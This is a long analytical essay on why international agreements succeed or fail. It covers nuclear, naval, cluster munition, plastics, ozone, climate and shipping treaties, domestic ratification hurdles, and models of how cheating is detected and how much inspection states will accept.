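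### A superpower bargain extended to others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with the United States and the Soviet Union, which were enemies in the 1960s but both wanted to prevent more countries from becoming nuclear powers. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965. Under the treaty of 1968, states with nuclear weapons agreed not to spread them. The other states agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline.

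Washington and Moscow could not stop a third country from building a bomb just by signing a treaty, but they could offer protection and make it depend on restraint. The United States gave allies in Europe and Asia security guarantees if they went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. Many countries whose agreement could have become decisive if they had built nuclear weapons therefore had a strong reason not to build them. Asterisk compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Much of the pressure came after India's 1974 nuclear test, when the great powers pressed their allies harder and the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common guidelines.

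The bargain worked less well with countries that the superpowers could not control. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa refused to join at first, and four of the six built nuclear weapons. This doesn't prove that superpower pressure explains the difference, since countries chose whether to join. France and China stayed out until 1992, but both already had the bomb, so their refusal would have defeated the treaty's purpose only if they had helped other countries get it.

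The treaty also survived refusals that might have caused a different agreement to fail. India's bomb gave Pakistan a powerful reason to build its own, but it did not lead Sweden or Japan to build nuclear weapons. Whether one country's refusal causes an agreement to fail depends on how many other countries it would lead to refuse as well.

### Five navies and the ships they forgot to count

In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington, and within three months they agreed to limit their largest warships. For every five tons of battleship allowed to the United States and the same to Britain, Japan could have three, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. The powers scrapped dozens of ships, some still under construction, and with few exceptions agreed to build no new battleships for ten years. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States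 and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

The treaty stopped an expensive race to build battleships, but the navies began competing in cruisers instead. Negotiators had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but had not limited how many a navy could have. All five powers were soon building cruisers up to the permitted size. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to negotiate a limit on numbers, but the talks failed after six weeks. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones.

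Three years later in London, the same three countries agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, even though France and Italy refused to accept them. But when the United States and Britain would not grant Japan equality, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty. The treaty's limits on battleship numbers lapsed two years later, and in 1937 Japan began building the largest battleships in history. Five powers had signed the treaty, but its survival depended on the United States, Britain and Japan.

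Germany was not a party to the 1922 Washington treaty. The Versailles treaty had reduced its navy to a few old ships and limited new ones to 10,000 tons, so its agreement was not decisive at the time. In 1929 Germany began building a small, fast battleship within that limit, with heavier guns than any cruiser. France responded with a larger ship in 1932, and Italy responded to France with two still larger ones in 1934. These ships restarted a naval race in Europe, and none had to break the Washington limits to do so. A 1922 list of countries that could become decisive should have included Germany.

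### Bans without the great powers

By the mid-1990s, many governments wanted to ban anti-personnel mines but could not get a ban through the United Nations forum for such weapons, where any state could block a decision. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in a little over a year and sign a treaty banning the mines. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States joined Russia and China in not signing.

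Norway and others followed the same method with cluster munitions, which scatter many bomblets over a wide area. According to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), these negotiations differed from those in the stalled forum in that states committed to the goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. The convention was ready in 2008.

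According to Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 111 full parties in 2025, and another 12 states had signed but not ratified it. Vanuatu has since joined, bringing the number of parties to 112. Wan and colleagues mistakenly give 111 as the number of states that signed.

The ban had a large effect on its members' arsenals. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) reports that all 41 parties with stockpiles to destroy have done so. Together the parties have destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. No party has used cluster munitions since the convention was adopted, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Some members would have discarded ageing stocks anyway, but Britain gave up a weapon it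 had fired in Iraq as recently as 2003.

The ban could not stop countries outside it from producing, using or transferring cluster munitions. Eighteen of these countries still produce the weapons or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia, China, India and both Koreas. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their war, and the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240% more than the year before.

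Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has damaged the reputations of countries that use the weapon. If so, the damage has not been enough to stop states at war from using it. China regularly votes for the annual United Nations resolution supporting the convention but has not joined, so a vote in favour is poor evidence of consent. Members also cannot ignore what outsiders do. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and five countries have left the mine ban.

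Whether the great powers' agreement was decisive for the Convention on Cluster Munitions depends on which of its goals is considered. Members could stop using the weapons and clear their own land without the great powers, and 18 of the 28 affected parties have declared their clearance complete. But the convention also aims to end the suffering from cluster munitions for all time, and any one of several military powers can prevent that by itself. A government considering a treaty without the great powers should decide beforehand which of these results would make the treaty worth having.

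### What consensus did to the plastics treaty

Negotiations on a United Nations treaty to end plastic pollution began in 2022 and were supposed to take two years (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). Sessions in Busan in 2024 and Geneva in 2025 ended without agreement (Jendrischik, *Plastikabkommen*, 2026), and governments will try again in Nairobi in March 2027.

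The main dispute in the plastics treaty talks is whether to limit production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that about 100 countries want the treaty to deal with rising production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, and the European Union says it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The draft rules would allow a vote as a last resort, but some governments have disputed that provision since 2023, and delegates have worked by consensus. *India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights* (2026) reports that in June 2026 India opposed a cap on production and insisted on consensus for all decisions.

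A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. If each of 180 delegations had an independent 1% chance of finding a text intolerable, the chance that none of them would object is only about 16%. With five delegations it would be 95%. (Real objections are not independent, since countries with similar industries tend to object together, so the true chance for a large group may be better than this.)

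Consensus also pushes whoever writes the text to satisfy the least willing parties. By August 2026, campaigners were complaining that a new negotiating document weakened key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). The version that delegates had by early December includes wording that could let them leave production out of the treaty altogether. The chair, Julio Cordano, defends his document by saying that everybody must be able to accept the result. Environmental groups say it favours the plastics industry. Both may be right, because a text that every oil producer can accept is unlikely to limit production.

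A consensus rule gives every country a veto, including many whose absence would hardly affect the amount of plastic in the sea. Voting would remove the veto but would not make the large producers join, and they might take over production that members gave up. The 100 or so countries that want action could restrict imports from non-members, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. But plastic is in so many goods that the restrictions would have to be very broad, as they would for greenhouse gases.

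### Why a small number may help

The cases give only weak support to the usual argument for small groups, that fewer parties can bargain more easily. Five naval powers reached agreement in 1922, but three of them failed to do so in 1927, and more than 100 governments finished the cluster munitions ban within two years. Opposed interests and the voting rule seem to matter at least as much as the number of delegations. The larger study of treaties found smaller effects for those negotiated in larger forums, but that pattern was only suggestive.

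Parties may also find it easier to watch one another when there are few of them, particularly if they are neighbours, who deal with each other often and can soon reward good conduct or punish bad. The best examples, the American and Soviet missile treaties, had only two parties but also relied on satellites and, later, inspections, so we cannot tell from them what the small number contributed by itself.

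The best-supported explanation is that each member of a small group gets more of the benefit from its own restraint. In the example of 100 countries, one country's restraint produces a total benefit of 100, of which it keeps 1. If only 25 countries shared the same total, each would keep 4, which is more than the cost of 3.5, so all of them would act without a treaty. Barrett's model strongly supports this explanation, because 96 countries stay out even though bargaining is free and everyone can see what everyone else does. He finds that three countries can be too many, or 200 few enough, depending on the costs and benefits. The ozone case fits, since the United States expected to gain from its own cuts whatever others did. Young likewise finds that an environmental regime seems to need a coalition of influential states willing to lead, though it does not need one dominant power.

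This support comes mostly from theory and one famous success, so it is far from conclusive. If the idea is right, excluding countries from the negotiations does little good unless those that remain would receive most of the benefit. It can do harm if an excluded country can defeat the agreement's purpose, or soon will be able to.

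## Weighing what each party gives up and who resists at home

A government that could defeat an agreement by staying out will want to know what it would gain by joining, what it would give up, and who at home would object. An analyst can anticipate the answers by drawing up a ledger for each decisive party, with six entries:

1. Benefit: what the party gains from the agreement, and how much of that it could get by acting alone.
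2. Cost of restraint: what it gives up, compared with what it would have done anyway.
3. Substitutes: what could replace the restricted activity, how soon and at what price.
4. Private gains: which firms or groups would profit from the rules.
5. Payments: what it would pay to other parties or receive from them.
6. Penalties: what it would suffer for staying out, or for joining.

Each entry also notes who in the country would bear it, because a country can gain overall while its most influential people lose. Suppose the country that discharges 50 tonnes of waste into the lake would pay $100 million a year to clean it up and would gain $130 million from the recovered fishery. If three factories pay the whole cost and a million households share the benefit, each factory loses about $33 million and each household gains $130. The factory owners will hire lobbyists, while few of the households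 will even write a letter. A cleaner process that cost only $40 million would triple the country's net gain and cut each factory's loss to about $13 million. If one of the three factories owned the patent on that process, it might start lobbying for the treaty.

### The American ledger for ozone and for climate

Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) gives the figures behind the American positions on the two treaties. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the Montreal estimates in the late 1980s, and the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer made the Kyoto estimates.

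| American ledger | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | About 0 |
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Net result if all comply | +3,554 | −313 |
| Substitutes | In use for spray cans, in development for other uses | Few at a similar price to coal and oil |
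| Private gains | Makers of substitutes | Sellers of emission permits, mostly abroad |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals | None |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's estimated benefit was lives saved. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if countries halved their use of CFCs. Over such a long period, the estimated benefit depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to future lives, and the EPA gave them considerable weight.

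Acting alone would have benefited the United States, but only by delaying ozone loss. American action alone would have reduced the expected loss by 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but the expected loss by 2100 only from 50% to 49%, because other countries' emissions would have grown. With the agreement, the expected loss in 2100 was 1.2%. About three-fifths of the benefit depended on other countries.

Kyoto's cost was far more uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer put it at $91 billion if firms could buy emission permits anywhere in the world and $852 billion if they could not trade effectively. The table shows their most likely figure, which assumes trading among the industrialised countries. Even the lowest figure is more than seven times the estimated benefit, so the United States would lose under each of these trading assumptions. That result depends on the estimated benefit, which was small because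 Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100 and expected the United States to suffer less from warming than most countries.

Other economists were more favourable to Kyoto. Barrett's *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) found that the total benefits of the cuts should exceed their costs if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest, though he doubted they would. Sunstein, by contrast, uses Nordhaus and Boyer's work to derive a net loss for the world of roughly $120 billion to $240 billion. He concedes that modest changes in the assumptions, such as giving more weight to the future, could greatly increase the benefits.

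Such figures had some influence inside the American government in 1987, when a cost-benefit study helped to settle a dispute between departments. The link is weaker for Kyoto, because Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, three years after the Senate had made its opposition clear. Sunstein accepts that few senators consult such studies, and argues only that senators shared a rough sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little. According to a 2008 summary of the debate, the lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable here and that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems.

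The Senate's votes support Sunstein's view up to a point. In 1987 senators voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone, and the next year they approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, they voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy, or that bound rich countries without limiting developing countries over the same period. The Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, since it gave developing countries ten extra years. Senators may have had good reason to be stricter about climate, because emissions in China and India were growing fast, but the expected cost probably also made them stricter.

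### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals in the mid-1980s, according to *The Paris Agreement* (Young, 2016). In the 1970s one of its executives told a Senate panel that the case against CFCs was purely speculative. In 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze, and later supported a phase-out.

Sunstein thinks DuPont's reasons remain unclear but suggests several. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had its reputation to consider. It was also making progress on substitutes and could expect to do better in that market than its foreign rivals. DuPont warned that an agreement had to cover as many countries as possible, or production would move to countries outside it. The protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders therefore protected DuPont's investment too.

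Britain had more to lose from a ban on CFC spray cans than the United States did. The United States had banned most of them in 1978, so when it proposed in 1983 that other countries do the same, it would have given up almost nothing. Britain still made the cans and earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs. Its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had influence with the government, and Britain helped lead the opposition. By 1990 the company saw a chance to profit from substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out of CFCs.

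India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of the CFCs. They wanted refrigerators, and their own estimates of the benefit were low. Richer parties offered them money as well as the ten extra years. The money came through the Multilateral Fund, which a 1990 amendment added to the protocol to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. Sunstein puts the fund's initial size at $400 million. That is less than 2% of what the EPA expected the controls to cost the United States, and about 0.02% of the $2.2 trillion that other countries' participation was worth to Americans on the EPA's figures. The willing countries gained so much that they could afford to pay the reluctant ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no party has ever withdrawn from the protocol.

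Kyoto would also have moved money between countries, much of it to countries that had to do nothing. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, but economic collapse had already cut its emissions to 70% of that level by 1997, and it could sell the difference as permits. Nordhaus and Boyer expected permits to bring Russia and other European countries $112 billion. Germany promised a cut of 8% when its emissions had already fallen by 10%, largely because East German industry had collapsed. Britain had already made more than half of its promised cut. Sunstein concludes that the United States was by far the largest loser and that many of the treaty's supporters had promised very little.

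Ratifying was also a poor sign that a government had accepted the cost of cutting emissions. Between 1990 and 2003, emissions rose by 24% in Canada, which ratified Kyoto and later left it, and by 13% in the United States, which never ratified.

### Whether cheap substitutes explain the difference

A common explanation for the contrast is that industry could replace CFCs cheaply and could not replace fossil fuels. This is true, but the table suggests that it accounts for the smaller part of the difference in the American ledgers. Kyoto's estimated cost was about 15 times Montreal's, while Montreal's estimated benefit was about 300 times Kyoto's. If controls on CFCs had cost $325 billion, the United States would still have come out more than $1,000 billion ahead by acting alone. Kyoto's cost would have had to fall by 96% before the country broke even. (These comparisons ignore inflation between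 1985 and 1990, which is far too small to matter here.)

Substitutes probably did more to reduce resistance at home. The ozone treaty benefited millions of people, many not yet born, but its costs fell on a few chemical companies and their customers. Once DuPont, the best-organised opponent of controls, expected to sell the replacements, it had a reason to support controls. Nothing similar happened with coal, and in 2016 Young still found little sign that the coal industry was losing its power to obstruct American policy.

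Young observes that solving an environmental problem often costs a fraction of what opponents forecast. Some of the gap is exaggeration, and some arises because firms start looking for cheaper methods only when they have to comply. Both explanations fit the ozone case, at different stages. Alternatives to CFC spray cans were already cheap, and American consumers had cut their aerosol purchases by more than half before the 1978 ban. For other uses, the rules seem to have driven much of the search for substitutes. The ban gave American firms a reason to look for them, and the prospect of a treaty promised a world market. The controls then cost even less than the EPA's estimate of $21 billion.

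A strict enough rule may not always produce a substitute. DuPont's chemists were already making progress when the company changed its position, so the treaty may have sped up a substitute that was already within reach. Most of the governments that signed the whaling convention in 1946 had an active whaling industry. By 1982, when members voted to set all commercial quotas to zero, other products had already replaced whale oil for most purposes, and several important members, including Britain and the United States, no longer had a whaling industry to defend. The useful evidence for a negotiator is whether a working replacement exists, at least as a prototype, and whether any firm in a decisive country expects to profit from it.

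Barrett gives enforcement more weight than costs or substitutes. Kyoto was a single agreement covering every sector and several gases, which in principle let countries make the cheapest cuts first, but it could be enforced only as well as its weakest part. He recommends separate agreements for separate sectors, each with penalties that suit it. Governments have since tried this with shipping, as discussed later in this section.

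### When the cost is a useful weapon

In arms control, the main thing a state gives up is military advantage. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of bullets that leave glass in the body, where X-rays cannot find it. States can give these up easily because they cause extra suffering and have no military advantage over ordinary bullets. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers and the earlier rules on submarine warfare make a more informative comparison.

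| Entry | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Do not use lasers designed to blind people permanently | Bring the crew to safety before sinking the ship |
| Main benefit | A state's own soldiers keep their sight | Safer crews and supplies, above all for countries that depend on imports |
| Military cost | Small | Loss of surprise, and danger to the submarine |
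| Substitutes | Ordinary weapons; lasers for aiming and dazzling remain legal | Few, for a navy that is weak on the surface |
| Penalty for breaking the rule | The enemy can blind soldiers too | Slight, for a state with few merchant ships left at sea |

Armies gave up little when they accepted the ban on blinding lasers, because they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier and could keep most of their lasers. There has been no known large-scale use of blinding lasers in war, but no army has yet had to choose between blinding the enemy and losing, so the ban has not faced a hard test.

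The rules limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships had a much harder test. Germany's attacks helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917. The main naval powers then restated the rules in 1930 and 1936, and Germany accepted them. In 1939 Germany again began with restrictions and loosened them within months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American navy had done the same in the Pacific.

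Military usefulness is a good explanation for the difference, but the form of the rules could also explain it. The laser rule is an outright ban, while the submarine rule was conditional, and conditional rules tend to fail in war whatever the weapon. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that a peacetime estimate of what a party gives up can mislead. In 1936 a navy gave up nothing by following the submarine rule, because it had no enemy merchant ships to sink. An analyst should therefore make two estimates of what a party gives up, one for peacetime and one for a war that the party is losing.

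An estimate of what a state gives up under a weapons ban should also account for what the state may do if the other side breaks the ban. Before ratifying the 1925 ban on using poison gas, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy failed to comply. They gave up less as a result, since they could keep gas in reserve, and they warned others that using gas first would bring retaliation.

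### A shipping plan whose supporters faced the penalties

International shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, and countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement do not cover it (Carbon Brief, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). In 2023 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, agreed to bring these emissions to net zero by around 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft plan, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16 (Schuler, 2025, *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*). It would limit the emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Some of the money would help developing countries clean up their own shipping.

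Adoption required a further vote with a two-thirds majority. That August, four members of the American cabinet announced their opposition in a *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). The United States told other governments that they could face higher tariffs, visa restrictions and extra port charges if they did not reject the plan, according to SWZ Maritime's *IMO postpones decision on shipping's Net-Zero Framework* (2025). In October the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, as DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports.

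Whereas the Montreal Protocol penalized countries for staying out, here a powerful opponent threatened to penalize them for voting yes. Such threats can work even when they are small compared with what is at stake. Suppose adopting the plan would be worth 100 to a country, but its vote has only a 2% chance of deciding the result. Voting yes is then worth only 2 to that country, so the threat of losing 3 is enough to change its vote. If many countries reason this way, they can together reject a plan that most of them want.

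The countries most open to pressure were not the largest polluters. The Philippines supplies more seafarers than any other country, and several Caribbean islands depend on cruise ships, so TerraDaily expected visa restrictions and sanctions to hurt them in particular. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, told AFP that he had never experienced a meeting like it in 28 years (*UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize*, 2025).

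Intimidation is unlikely to explain every vote for delay. According to S&P Global, China voted with India and Panama to postpone the plan, despite having reaffirmed its support shortly before, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained. Greece and Cyprus have large shipping interests. Some supporters may also have preferred a delay to a defeat or a weak victory. Members with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote to adopt by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. This gives particular weight to countries such as Panama, where many foreign owners register their ships.

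If all 49 opponents of delay had voted to adopt the plan, and all 57 supporters of delay had voted against it, adoption would have received 46%, far below two-thirds. This probably understates the support, because a country could vote for delay without opposing the plan. But the plan's position did not improve much. In May 2026 observers thought that slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted it, according to Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the plan came through another round of talks in September largely intact.

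On 4 December 2026 the members did not hold the special session at which they were due to vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports Dominguez's explanation that forcing a decision that divided the members would have made later work on guidelines and verification harder. Instead, the members approved the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

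Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the approved plan had two sets of emission limits, with different charges for missing each. The outline starts with a single set that would split in two later, but gives neither the date of the split nor the new limits. Under an idea borrowed from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, a company whose ships exceeded the limits could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the common fund, and could earn a return on the investment. One delegate told Carbon Brief, "No one really knows how it is supposed to work."

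The investment option would let shipowners possibly profit from money they would otherwise pay out, and would reduce the payments that vulnerable countries could expect. It may win over some opponents but lose supporters. Tonga has stated its "fundamental concern" about parts of the text. Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, said his country might take the fight elsewhere, including to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Delay could also prolong the use of oil, because large ships last about 25 years and one that enters service in 2030 could still be burning it in 2055.

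Shipping looks like a good candidate for the kind of separate agreement that Barrett recommends, because ports can inspect and detain ships, as they did with oil tankers. But being easy to enforce did not get the plan adopted, because opponents could block it before it took effect.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

A government that expects to gain more from a treaty than it gives up may still be unable to ratify it. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden, call this the highest threshold among democracies.

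President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999. Only 48 senators voted in favour and 51 voted against, when approval required 67 votes if all 100 voted. The United States would have given up almost nothing immediately, because it had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Opponents worried about losing the option to test. They doubted that American warheads would stay reliable for decades without tests, and that anyone could detect a small test by a country that cheated. Comparing the treaty only with current American behaviour would have missed what these senators thought they were giving up.

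The Senate never voted on Kyoto. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but promised not to submit it for ratification without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Congress also barred the EPA from spending money to issue rules to implement it. Benedick, the American negotiator at Montreal, later wrote that everyone on both sides of the Atlantic had known in 1997 that the United States could not join Kyoto as drafted. Other governments went ahead even though the Senate had published its conditions before they met.

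A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement instead of a treaty, as President Obama did with the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. His successor left the deal three years later, also without needing the Senate's approval. Obstacles can also arise outside legislatures. In China, ratification seems to depend more on strategic calculation and on bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

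### What a two-day study can show about ratification

In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 128 arms-control agreements to examine whether better treaty design could prevent such failures. They did this during a research event in April 2026, at which about 60 people spent two days with the centre's data. For each agreement, they compared the ratification gap (the share of signatories that have not ratified) with three design features: the number of ways to verify compliance, whether it has procedures for violations and disputes, and whether it is bilateral or multilateral.

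None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a treaty's design is very little help in predicting whether states will follow through, and that domestic politics is probably the explanation.

The finding is some evidence against the worry that strict inspections drive signatories to abandon treaties. If they regularly did, some sign of it should have appeared among the 128 agreements, and the weak relationship found there points the other way. The broader conclusion goes further than the evidence supports.

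Design may have an effect that these data cannot show. Large gaps are concentrated in a handful of agreements, so a few unusual cases can hide a pattern or create one. The largest gap, 100%, is for the Iran deal, which negotiators designed not to need ratification. Counting verification methods is also crude, since a treaty with one very intrusive kind of inspection would score lower than one with three mild kinds.

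The gap also leaves out governments that never signed. If 100 states sign a weak treaty and 90 ratify it, the gap is 10%. If a strict treaty attracts only 20 signatories and all of them ratify, the gap is zero, even though the strict rules kept 80 states away. Negotiators may also have removed whatever their legislatures would reject before anyone signed. In both cases, the treaty's design would matter a great deal, but the comparison would miss its effect.

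Some of the figures are out of date too. The database lists 33 states that have signed the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 without ratifying it, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that United Nations records now show 25. They acknowledge that their explanation from domestic politics comes from earlier research and individual cases, not from their own test. The explanation is plausible, and the Senate's record supports it, but two days' work on the database has not shown that politics matters more than design.

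For a negotiator, which signatories have not ratified a treaty matters more than how many. About 95% of the states that signed the nuclear test ban have ratified it, a very high share by the standards of this database. But the United States and China have not, and the treaty cannot enter into force without them.

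## Working out how cheating would be noticed

Some of the senators who rejected the nuclear test ban feared that cheating would go unnoticed. A negotiator can examine such a fear by asking five questions about any proposed limit:

1. What quantity does the agreement limit?
2. Can outsiders see or count it?
3. Who does the looking?
4. How soon would a violation show?
5. Would there still be time to answer it?

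Suppose a country needs 12 months to build a forbidden weapon in secret, and its rival needs 5 months to respond. To have a response window of at least 5 months before the weapon is finished, the rival must notice the work within the first 7. If inspectors visit every two months and each visit has a 40% chance of finding the work, three visits fall within that time and give a 78% chance of finding it. Monthly visits would raise this to 97%. But if the country learns to build the weapon in 8 months, the rival must notice within 3. With visits every two months, only one comes early enough, so the chance falls to 40%, even though each visit is as likely to find the work as before.

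| Limit | What outsiders can see | Who looks | When a violation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (1922) | Huge hulls that take years to build | Spies and newspapers | Long before the ship is ready |
| Missiles in silos (1972) | Fixed launchers | Each side's satellites | Probably during construction |
| Medium-range missiles (1987) | Little, since launchers are small and mobile | Inspectors from the other side | When a missile leaves a watched factory |
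| Chemical weapons (1993) | Plants with recognisable equipment | International inspectors | At a visit, or years later if the site is secret |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Almost nothing | Other governments' intelligence services | Perhaps only after an accident or a defection |
| CFCs (1987) | Gas that collects in the air | Governments, which report on themselves, and scientists | After about five years, in the best-known case |

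### How much inspection is safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection, though it can deter cheating, is also the main obstacle to agreement. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state can always dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating too risky (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned (the security requirement), and often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

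In their model, one state may arm and the other may respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. In each period the first state can secretly pay a cost *c* for a probability *p* of getting a new weapon. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other side notices it with probability *m*. Either event ends the deal, and the cheat loses a reward *R*, which comes out of what the two sides save by not competing. If *G* is what the weapon would gain the cheat, compared with being caught and punished, the state keeps the deal when

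[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *pG* − *c*

Suppose *R* is 20, *G* is 60 and *c* is 1, leaving out the model's discount for delay. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the other side needs at least a 17% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20%, the other side needs at least a 44% chance.

The security requirement limits how high the chance of noticing cheating can be. If any inspection good enough to give a 30% chance would also reveal how to destroy the inspected state's air defences, that state will refuse the 44% chance its rival needs, and there will be no deal. If the two sides can redesign inspections to be safe up to 60%, any chance from 44% to 60% will be acceptable to both.

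The model predicts that states will agree without inspections when their own spies and satellites are good enough to detect cheating, and with inspections when they need them and can make them safe. Otherwise they will not agree. Failure to agree is more likely when the weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when it is kept near other secrets. For example, a ban on making the explosive material for nuclear bombs requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on assembling bombs from that material could require visits to many military bases.

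Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, which the United States took as a sign of guilt. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces big enough to conceal a programme were the places where he lived. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened his security, Iraq would have given inspectors full access and the 2003 war would not have happened. The pattern of obstruction is good evidence that Iraq would have given access. The claim about the war is weaker, because the United States had made Saddam's removal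 official policy in 1998 and might not have settled for his disarmament.

Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships because nobody could hide one. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspection to keep Germany weak. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of its navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that inspections would reveal the shortages and France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

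Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were large, but it doesn't show how much of that spending the conflict over inspection caused.

Several scholars would start from politics instead. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher 2019) criticizes technical accounts of arms control for neglecting relations between the leading countries. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on her earlier work to argue that governments decide for themselves how much doubt they can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. The two sides failed to agree, so that year's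 partial ban left out underground tests.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can hold out for stricter inspection only because strict inspection is dangerous to accept. This may explain why Moscow would not go from three inspections to seven, but it does not explain why Washington thought three were too few.

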